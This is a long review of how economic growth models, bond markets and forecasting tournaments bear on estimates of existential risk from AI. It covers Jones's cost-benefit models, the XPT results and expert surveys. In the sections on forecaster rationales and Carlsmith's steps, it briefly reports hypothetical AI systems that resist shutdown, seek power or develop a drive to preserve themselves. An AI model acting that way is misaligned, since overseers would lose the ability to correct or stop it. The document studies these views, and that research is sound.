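Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the simplest version of the model, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up".

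The calculation compares the value of the extra consumption with the value of the lives at stake. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption per person. The expected loss from the first year of AI use is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so the risk is worth taking. As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to their consumption. Society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

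How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, written γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. With c standing for consumption as a multiple of today's level, the results are:

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
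| Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | 6 + ln(c) | 7c − 1 |
| Level of c at which this value reaches 10 | e⁴, or about 55 | 11/7, or about 1.57 |
| Years of 10% growth needed to get there | 40 | 4.5 |
| Total risk of extinction accepted | 33% | 4% |

The 33% comes from taking a 1% annual risk for 40 years, which gives 1 − e^(−0.4). If the annual risk is 2% instead, the loss in the first year is 12% and the gain is still only 10%, so society should never start, whatever the value of γ.

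In a second version, society faces the whole risk at once, when it switches the AI on. With γ at 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. Even infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1%, because of the ceiling on wellbeing. If the AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%, because the extra years of life directly offset the risk of death.

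The 29% and 33% figures are the amounts of risk that a society with certain preferences should accept, though they could easily be mistaken for forecasts of extinction when quoted alone. The 33% depends on the assumed annual risk of 1%, and would fall to zero if that were 2%. The 29% limit would be the same even if the true risk were one in a million.

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the value that US government agencies place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than average annual GDP per person. The main example assumes that the risk of extinction is 1% over about a decade and that spending could remove up to half of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%.

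The model calculates that 0.67% probability of extinction only by subtracting the effect of spending from the assumed 1%. The recommended spending depends just as heavily on that assumption. Halving the initial risk to 0.5% roughly halves the best level of spending, and at 0.1% the best level is zero. Ten million simulations used initial risks between 0% and 2% and varied the assumptions about how well the spending works. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

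Jones treats 1% as a reasonable benchmark and cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers to support taking the risk seriously. Their median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Because Jones draws on these forecasts, a forecaster who treated the model as separate evidence of high risk would be reasoning in a circle.

### Growth as a way out of danger

Other economists have modelled how risk changes as a society develops. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it has the technology to destroy itself but isn't rich enough for people to be willing to spend much on safety. In the model, faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the chances of long-run survival. Under some assumptions, though, an eventual catastrophe is unavoidable.

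*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two reasons why speeding up all technology equally could lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Society spends less time at each dangerous stage, and it sooner becomes rich enough to pay for safety. As an invented example of the first reason, suppose an existing technology carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year until someone develops a defence. If the defence takes 100 years, the total risk is just under 10%. If research goes twice as fast, the defence takes 50 years and the total risk is just under 5%.

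This benefit exists only if the danger builds up with time. If each new invention carries a fixed risk, perhaps because the first test could go wrong, a society that invents twice as fast faces the same total risk in half the time. AI may also speed up some technologies more than others, and could make weapons easier to build long before it helps anyone defend against them.

In their 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that stagnation isn't safe once a risky technology exists, so the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This usefully corrects the idea that slower is always safer, but it doesn't show that 30% growth would be safe.

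Critics doubted the link between wealth and safety from the start. In a 2019 forum discussion titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. That objection seems especially strong for AI, where companies and governments already compete to be first. Another commenter welcomed the work but thought such a simple model shouldn't change people's beliefs much.

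In these models, faster growth may raise the risk of catastrophe over the next few decades but lower the risk that one ever happens. Most surveys and tournaments ask about a fixed date such as 2100, so the long-run result doesn't justify a low forecast for this century.

### What interest rates might reveal

A different approach is to look for a probability in financial markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected either explosive growth or extinction would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die, and when people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

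The simplest version is a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate (not the returns to research, also written r), g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ (rho) measures how much people discount the future. σ (sigma) measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The risk of extinction is part of ρ, so an annual risk of 5% would add about five percentage points to r.

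In the online post where they first made the argument, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have risen since. In an interview for Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He regards the argument as a rough check that counts against growth of 10% or 30% arriving soon, and says that growth of 5% would be hard to detect this way.

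For forecasts of catastrophe, the check is weaker still. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, show that "doom" and "bliss", meaning extinction and the end of material scarcity, affect bond prices in exactly the same way, because money is useless after either. Their formula also shows how little a modest probability matters. If investors see a 10% chance that a bond's payment in 30 years will be worthless to them, they pay about 10% less for it today. Spread over 30 years, that raises the annual yield by only about a third of a point. Other probabilities give these results, if nothing else changes:

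| Chance of doom or bliss within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.01 |
| 3% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 8 |

The first two rows use the XPT's estimates of the risk of extinction caused by AI by 2100, first from superforecasters and then from AI experts. Even if all that risk fell within 30 years, the difference between the two estimates would change the interest rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Ordinary news can move rates by more than that in a day. Interest rates therefore can't show which group is right, although they do suggest that investors are far from certain of either doom or bliss.

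### Objections and later evidence

Chow and colleagues accept several exceptions to their argument. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more in case they end up among the losers. New goods could keep extra money valuable even as people get richer, and people who care only about their income relative to others would gain nothing from growth that raises everyone's income. In the last two cases, growth wouldn't raise interest rates, but the risk of extinction still would. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the broader objection that growth's effect on saving may depend on what kind of growth AI brings.

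Interest rates also depend on who gets the gains from AI. The average person may become richer while most bondholders don't. In an economic model that accounts for such differences between households, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11% (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Competition for wealth could have the opposite effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households that are richer when transformative AI arrives will control more of it. In this model, people compete to build up wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates substantially without any change in the risk of extinction.

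The data are puzzling too. In the 2026 revision of their paper, retitled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected general AI sooner. When corrected for the number of bonds tested, the result was statistically significant in a window of three weeks either side of a release, but not in a six-week window.

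In a simple model, the falls in yields imply that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth, or a lower chance of doom or bliss. Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations, such as rich households that gain from AI putting their savings into safe bonds, but can't choose between them. Kung and colleagues, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that good AI news improves the outlook for the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. A full explanation would also have to account for what Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

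Some commentators think the predicted rise has begun. A Reuters columnist argued in 2026 that long-term bond markets may finally be adjusting to AI investment. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested a similar idea using four estimates of the natural rate, which is the real interest rate expected after temporary disturbances pass. Many estimates of the natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But over the three-day periods around AI releases, the four estimates fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, so the rise must have happened at other times.

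Company investment suggests higher expectations than bonds do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and would risk bankruptcy if profits didn't grow to match. This spending is evidence that the firms expect AI to raise productivity a great deal. It reveals little about the risk of extinction, because profits would be worthless to a company after extinction.

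### What a forecaster could take from the models

A forecaster could reasonably use growth and takeoff models to estimate when powerful AI will arrive, how quickly it will improve and how likely explosive growth is. The arrival date matters a great deal for near-term risk, because transformative AI that arrives in 2050 can't cause a catastrophe by 2040.

Over longer periods, the date AI arrives matters much less than the annual risk after it arrives. At a constant 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe, the total risk by 2100 is about 6.5% if AI arrives at the end of 2032 (METR's median for near-complete automation of AI research) and about 5% if it arrives in 2050 (the median in Cotra's original model). At a 0.01% annual risk, the totals are about 0.7% and 0.5%. The 18-year difference in arrival dates changes the total risk by about a quarter, while a tenfold difference in annual risk changes it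 almost tenfold.

Jones's formula can add up an annual risk over many years, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work gives reasons why that risk might rise and then fall, but neither provides a way to measure it. To do that, a forecaster needs a view on whether developers can make AI systems follow human intentions, how people might misuse them, and whether companies would stop if they saw signs of danger. The growth and takeoff models don't address these questions, and Jones's models represent them with one assumed number.

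## What reasons do forecasters give for their risk estimates?

People who explain their forecasts of AI risk write mostly about how an AI system could kill people, what might lead it to do so, and how well humans would defend themselves. They mention formal models mainly when arguing about when advanced AI will arrive, and usually by citing a number from someone else's work. The richest evidence comes from the XPT, whose participants wrote more than five million words about their forecasts across all its topics.

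### The 2022 tournament

The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages between June and October 2022. As Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next combined the two groups into mixed teams, and finally asked each team to look at the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their numbers at every stage. Hadshar reports these median forecasts for AI:

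| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Extinction here includes any fall in the world population to below 5,000. The AI experts' medians come from only about 30 people. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 nearer-term questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

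These views date from 2022, and participants last updated their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organisers contacted a few of them again in May 2023, and Astral Codex Ten reported that most of those few kept their forecasts. A later survey of thousands of AI researchers, cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), found that roughly 40% gave AI more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes. The median respondent therefore gave a chance of 10% or less, not far from the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave for catastrophe, although the questions differ.

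The XPT's rewards probably affected what people wrote. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. A participant who ran a growth model and reached an unusual number gained no direct reward for it. The fifth of each group who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower risks of extinction by 2100, with medians of 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the expert figure comes from five people. The superforecasters' advantage in this task came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known.

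### Reasons about extinction

Each team summarised its members' arguments, and Hadshar sorts these summaries under six questions: whether advanced AI will arrive in time, whether it could cause a catastrophe, whether it would have an incentive to do so, whether it would emerge suddenly, whether its goals would conflict with human ones, and whether people would give it power. Growth and takeoff models bear on when advanced AI arrives and how suddenly it emerges. A forecaster who accepts a model's output still has to judge the other four questions.

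Teams with low forecasts relied heavily on logistical arguments. One team said that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Another noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to tribes that don't depend on the wider world, and argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Other forecasters expected armed forces to fight back, governments to regulate AI once it became dangerous, and commanders to keep nuclear weapons out of its control.

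Teams with high forecasts listed engineered pathogens, nuclear war, self-replicating nanobots and attacks on supply chains as risks. They argued that an AI might act first to stop people from shutting it down, or might use up resources that people need to live. Some worried that companies would put profit before safety. One team cited an earlier forecasting contest whose participants had underestimated progress on most AI tests but overestimated it on the one test related to safety.

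Most of this reasoning relies on scenarios and analogies, with very little arithmetic. It is also narrow. The argument about remote tribes, for example, is a good reason to doubt that AI will kill almost everyone, but it has no bearing on whether people could permanently lose control of their future. A forecaster who relied on it might give a much higher probability of existential catastrophe than of extinction.

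### Reasons about timelines and growth

The arguments about when advanced AI would arrive were more quantitative. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that forecasters who expected it soon pointed to recent language models and to scaling laws, the regular improvements that come from using more data and computing power. Those who expected it later thought AI would need new breakthroughs, or that the last few per cent of the problem would take most of the work. They also cited decades of overoptimistic predictions.

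One team traced its disagreement mainly to how far back its members looked. Those who projected from the previous year or two expected AI within a decade, while those who considered 75 years of AI research expected it much later. The same choice of base rate divides forecasters of economic growth. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many superforecasters saw recent progress as another round of hype. McCluskey also thought the tournament had spread its discussions too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to focus on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, which is the question takeoff models address.

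The organisers asked about growth in the tournament and again in a survey afterwards. The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world to a comparable degree. The median answers were:

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth above 15% in some year by 2100 (tournament) | 2.75% | 19% | 25% |
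| Growth above 15% in some year by 2100 (survey) | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Growth above 15% in some year by 2070 (survey) | 3.75% | 16% | 15% |
| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 13% | 25% | 20% |

Only five AI experts answered the growth question in the tournament, compared with 23 in the survey, so the fall from 25% to 5% may mostly reflect who answered. Even so, the superforecasters were clearly sceptical about growth, though less so about AI itself. They expected that by 2060 a system would pass a demanding set of tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. The AI experts expected this by 2046.

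Karger thinks disagreement about growth is a key reason people disagree about risk, since those who expect similar AI can still differ about whether the economy will absorb it quickly, or gradually and under regulation. The survey's medians fit that explanation. Dividing them suggests that superforecasters would put the chance of explosive growth by 2070 at about 30% at most if AGI had arrived by then, compared with 75% for AI experts. These ratios are rough, because a group's median answers to two questions may not describe any one person.

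Some of the survey answers also contradict each other. All three groups gave a higher median probability to growth passing 15% by 2070 than by 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The same number of people answered both questions, so some participants must have given the earlier date a higher probability, which no growth model could produce. But the survey didn't reward accuracy, so the contradiction may be due more to haste than to the lack of a method.

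### How models appear in the rationales

Hadshar quotes team passages on extinction and timelines, but none of them describes anyone running a growth or takeoff model with their own inputs, which would be the fullest use of such a model. Individuals may have done so. A participant who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% later commented that it was probably now in the 30s, "though I haven't built an actual model lately". The participant didn't say in that comment what the earlier model contained.

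The clearest citation of a model comes from a team forecasting when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. It quoted a summary by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which included these estimates:

| Source of the estimate | By 2036 | By about 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | 80% |
| Davidson's comparison with earlier technologies | 8% | 13% | 20% |
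| Surveyed experts | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | more than 10% | about 50% | 67% |

The team called Karnofsky's figures "very thoughtful numbers". Two of the sources are formal models, but both concern when advanced AI will arrive, and neither includes a feedback loop from AI to research or growth. In another answer, the team suggested deferring somewhat to Cotra and the futurist Ray Kurzweil because both had studied the subject for a long time. Here the team used Cotra's forecast as expert testimony, and could have given it the same weight if Cotra had reached it without a model.

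Another team objected that the biological anchors method assumes "no major further bottlenecks are lurking". At least one member had evidently examined its assumptions and found a reason to discount it.

Forecasters use arguments from growth and takeoff models more often than they cite the models. Several teams wrote that AI might improve itself. One explained that AI could find more efficient algorithms and get more intelligence from the same computing power, the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion. Another guessed that AI would start to speed up research and economic growth after computing power had increased by another five to 15 orders of magnitude, or algorithms had improved by an equivalent amount. Of the quoted passages, this one is closest to a takeoff model because it has a threshold and a feedback loop. But it doesn't estimate how quickly research gets harder,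 so it can't be used to calculate the speed of the takeoff.

The quoted passages don't mention any growth model. Participants could have read Davidson's 2021 study of explosive growth, but the compute-centric model, Korinek and Suh's model and GATE all came out after the tournament. The lack of citations in 2022 is therefore weak evidence about what forecasters do now.

Most of the other reasons involve no formal model. Some participants probably started from published probabilities. A commenter on Hadshar's post noted that the background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and suspected that experts had stayed close to these numbers. Phrasing affected the general public's answers, with the median estimate of extinction risk falling from 5% to one in 15 million when the organisers changed the examples and asked for odds.

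The same commenter noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Cotra's and Davidson's models came from Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to that movement, so the experts were probably more likely to have come across the models. The team summaries can't confirm this, because they rarely identify who made an argument. In one participant's group, only about a third of the members joined the discussion.

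### What happened when analysts put the forecasts into models

Besides Epoch's Direct Approach, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, not the forecasters themselves, also ran Cotra's model on the tournament's forecasts. As Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the analysts replaced Cotra's assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms with the superforecasters' forecasts:

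| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations that one dollar buys | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ (2024) |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
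| Output: chance that a developer can afford the computation by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Output: the same by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2050, later revised to 2040 | about 2090 |

Spending made the biggest difference. Cotra expected that by 2040 a company might spend $100 billion on computing power for a single training run. A cost of $35 million in 2024 that doubled every 8.4 years would reach only about $130 million by then. Many superforecasters estimated current costs and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra worked backwards from what large companies could afford.

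Some of the other differences come from the forecasting questions. The superforecasters forecast the retail price of chips, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay a third to a half of that price. The superforecasters also forecast faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did, but only for classifying images, where Cotra would also expect faster progress than in general AI.

The analysts had no XPT forecasts for the model's most important input, the amount of computation that transformative AI would need, so they kept Cotra's estimate. Based on comments during the tournament, Hadshar thinks participants would probably have rejected the model's assumptions, so the 2090 date isn't their own view. Even with Cotra's estimate held fixed, the superforecasters' most optimistic inputs give a median of about 2065, and their most cautious inputs give a date after 2100.

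With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives results that are close to their direct forecasts on some questions and far from them on others. It gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, which is about nine times the 3.75% they gave for growth above 15% by then, but less than three times the 13% they gave for AGI. For 2050, it gives 20%, close to the 20.5% chance they gave that Bostrom would have affirmed that AGI exists. These comparisons use different definitions of advanced AI, so neither the close match nor the larger gaps show whether the superforecasters used the model.

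A forecaster who relied on a model would still have to choose one, and different models can give different dates. With the superforecasters' inputs, the Direct Approach gives a median date of 2065, 25 years earlier than Cotra's model does. The two models share much of their structure, but Hadshar explains that the Direct Approach uses scaling laws instead of biology to estimate the computation needed, and more recent data for its other inputs.

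### Would accepting explosive growth change their risk estimates?

Respondents to the survey after the tournament also estimated the risk of human extinction if AGI or explosive growth arrived by 2070. These conditional forecasts give a rough idea of how much a growth model could change people's minds about risk. The first row below covers only tournament participants who also answered the survey, so its figures differ from the main results.

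| Extinction risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| If growth exceeds 15% in some year by 2070 | 1% | 3% |

Suppose one person held all of the superforecasters' median estimates, including a 3.75% chance of explosive growth by 2070. The risk that comes with such growth is 3.75% × 1%, or about 0.04%. The risk without it must be about 0.19% for the total to be 0.225%. If this person accepted the 35% chance of explosive growth from Cotra's model, the overall risk would rise to about 0.48%. With the 53% from the Direct Approach, it would rise to about 0.62%.

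Even certainty about explosive growth would raise the estimate to only 1%, half the AI experts' unconditional estimate. So much of the gap between the groups must come from what they expect powerful AI to do after it arrives. These figures are only informative as approximations, because the calculation treats rounded answers as exact, and the survey didn't define extinction precisely or limit the conditional questions to extinction caused by AI.

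The AI experts estimated twice as much risk after AGI as after explosive growth. They may have taken a fast-growing economy as a sign that people were still in control. With 23 respondents, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Splitting the risk into steps

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, notes that no standard method exists for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. One influential approach comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied the question for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith splits the danger from power-seeking AI into steps, each of which assumes the earlier ones. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's probabilities for the first four by 2070:

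| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build, and afford, AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making unsafe AI that still looks attractive | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause great harm, such as more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |

These probabilities multiply to about 14%. Two more steps, from great harm to a permanent loss of human power and from there to existential catastrophe, bring Carlsmith's estimate down to 5%.

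A model of AI timelines could supply only the first probability. Replacing Carlsmith's 65% with the 35% that Cotra's model gives using the superforecasters' inputs would cut the 14% to about 7%, if both figures referred to the same kind of AI. The remaining steps depend on judgements about incentives, safety and how people would respond. Asking superforecasters for a probability at each step can show whether they disagree with Carlsmith about when AI will arrive or about what happens afterwards, but not how they chose each number.

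One XPT participant recalled that about an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's steps and filled in their own numbers. Multiplying these numbers together counts as using a formal model in a broad sense, but it wasn't a growth or takeoff model, and every input was a judgement. The participant also suspected that the method pushes people towards about 5%, because they drift towards 50% on any step they find hard to imagine. For example, six steps at 60% each multiply to just under 5%.

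### What AI researchers agree and disagree about

The large survey that Field cites gives the researchers' probabilities but doesn't examine the beliefs behind their scepticism, so Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. Each statement was based on an objection that AI researchers had raised in interviews when responding to standard arguments for existential risk. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 transcripts and chose the top nine.

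None of the nine statements mentions economic growth or a takeoff. The closest are that AGI is too far away to worry about (42% of respondents agreed) and that existing methods can produce AGI (27% agreed). Others concern whether people could always turn off a misbehaving AI and whether advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself. This suggests that growth models weren't among the researchers' usual reasons for doubt. But the interviewers had presented arguments about AI behaviour, and people tend to respond to the arguments they are given.

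Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think others overstated the risks, while people who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to worry. The tool group also knew less about AI safety concepts. Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the correlations are modest, and worry could just as easily lead people to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the study, and only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

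Some experts were hostile to extrapolation in their written comments. Each respondent had read one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which forecasts rapid AI progress from past trends. When Field asked what was implausible about the reading, one respondent objected that its authors "extrapolate naively from a graph". Another compared the reasoning to Kurzweil's predictions from the number of transistors on a chip. Neither mentioned a growth or takeoff model, but people who distrust trend lines like this would probably also distrust a model that takes past trends as inputs. The readings had little effect on the group's beliefs, though only 87 people, divided among the four texts, reached the last part of the survey.

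### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of the panel's rationales to describe what participants thought would speed up or slow down AI. They found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An expert this uncertain could find a model's output plausible without changing their central forecast much.

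The panel's questions come closer to takeoff models than the XPT's did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes fourth-round questions about whether AI could speed up its own development enough to cause an explosion in capabilities. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes eighth-round forecasts of METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. Tadepalli's takeoff model uses the same measure as an input, so analysts could repeat Hadshar's exercise with newer forecasts and a model that includes a feedback loop.

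The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth round of the institute's survey, when the panel forecast the chance that AI would directly kill more than 10% of the world's population. Because the institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, researchers can test whether people who expect AI to accelerate its own development also give higher risk estimates. A correlation would not show that anyone had used a model to get from one belief to the other.

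The questions can also change the reasons people give. A panellist who has just forecast how far AI will speed up research is likely to write about a feedback loop, even if they wouldn't otherwise have thought of it. Some forecasts are also about other people's views of AI rather than the forecaster's own. In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress by the end of 2030. To answer well, a panellist needed to predict their colleagues' opinions, which growth and takeoff models don't contain. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics objected.

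## What happened when sceptics and worried experts forecast explosive growth?

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI risk sceptics and worried experts to forecast explosive growth and to say how their risk estimates would change if it happened. The sceptics thought it very unlikely, while the worried experts thought it almost as likely as not. They also disagreed about whether explosive growth would be a good or a bad sign, so even a growth model they all trusted would probably not have brought their risk estimates together.

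### Eight weeks of debate

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. It ran through April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reported the results, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025).

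The 11 sceptics came from the XPT, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had given notably good rationales. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The concerned group, like the XPT's experts, had therefore probably seen more of Cotra's and Davidson's models than the sceptics had.

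The organisers asked the sceptics to prepare by reading *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk. The series explains Cotra's biological anchors and Davidson's work on explosive growth to general readers. At least some of the sceptics absorbed it. One of them, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Flint (all the names are aliases), wrote about "PASTA", Karnofsky's term for AI that can automate scientific research. So unfamiliarity with the argument for explosive growth doesn't seem to explain the sceptics' low forecasts, though nobody recorded whether they looked at the equations behind it.

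The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, each between one sceptic and one concerned participant. Most sceptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. By the end, each side could summarise the other's main arguments well.

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse in which world GDP stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

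Most participants who changed their estimates explained why, and none mentioned a growth or takeoff model. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs cited the new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after GPT-4's release. One sceptic doubled a very low estimate because most other people's were higher.

Carlsmith's series of steps is the closest thing to a model in these explanations. One sceptic worked through the steps and got about 0.002%, a hundredth of their existing estimate of 0.2%. They lowered their estimate only to 0.1%, explaining that they had been keeping it high because 2100 was too far away to predict. The calculation influenced the forecast, but the sceptic's general caution about long-range prediction mattered more.

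### The forecasts of growth

Participants forecast whether world GDP would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in any year up to 2070, a question that closely resembled the XPT's growth question. They spent about an hour on it, compared with about ten minutes each on most of the project's other questions.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of such growth by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
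| Range of answers | 0.1% to 11.2% | 15% to 75% |
| Median risk of catastrophe if it happens | 0.5% | 26% |
| Median risk of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.1% | 19.75% |

Every sceptic gave explosive growth a lower probability than every concerned participant did. Across all 22 people, the correlation between forecasts of growth and estimates of risk was 0.72, the fourth highest for any of the project's 37 questions. This correlation is weaker evidence that beliefs about growth drive beliefs about risk than it seems, because the organisers had chosen two groups with very different risk estimates. If the groups also differ on growth, the overall correlation will be high even if, within each group, people who expect more growth are no more worried.

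The conditional forecasts suggest that disagreement about growth explains only a small part of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates. If a sceptic with the median answers accepted the concerned group's 43% chance of explosive growth, their risk estimate would be about 0.27% (43% × 0.5% plus 57% × 0.1%). That is more than double the sceptics' median but only about 1/90 of the concerned group's initial 25%.

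The groups also largely agreed that AI would become very capable. The sceptics put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450, though three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

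The sceptics' explanations for this delay correspond closely to inputs in growth models. They expected a "long tail" of important tasks that still needed people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought robots would lag behind software. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. A model would represent the long tail as a low elasticity of substitution combined with incomplete automation, and slow deployment as a low rate of automation.

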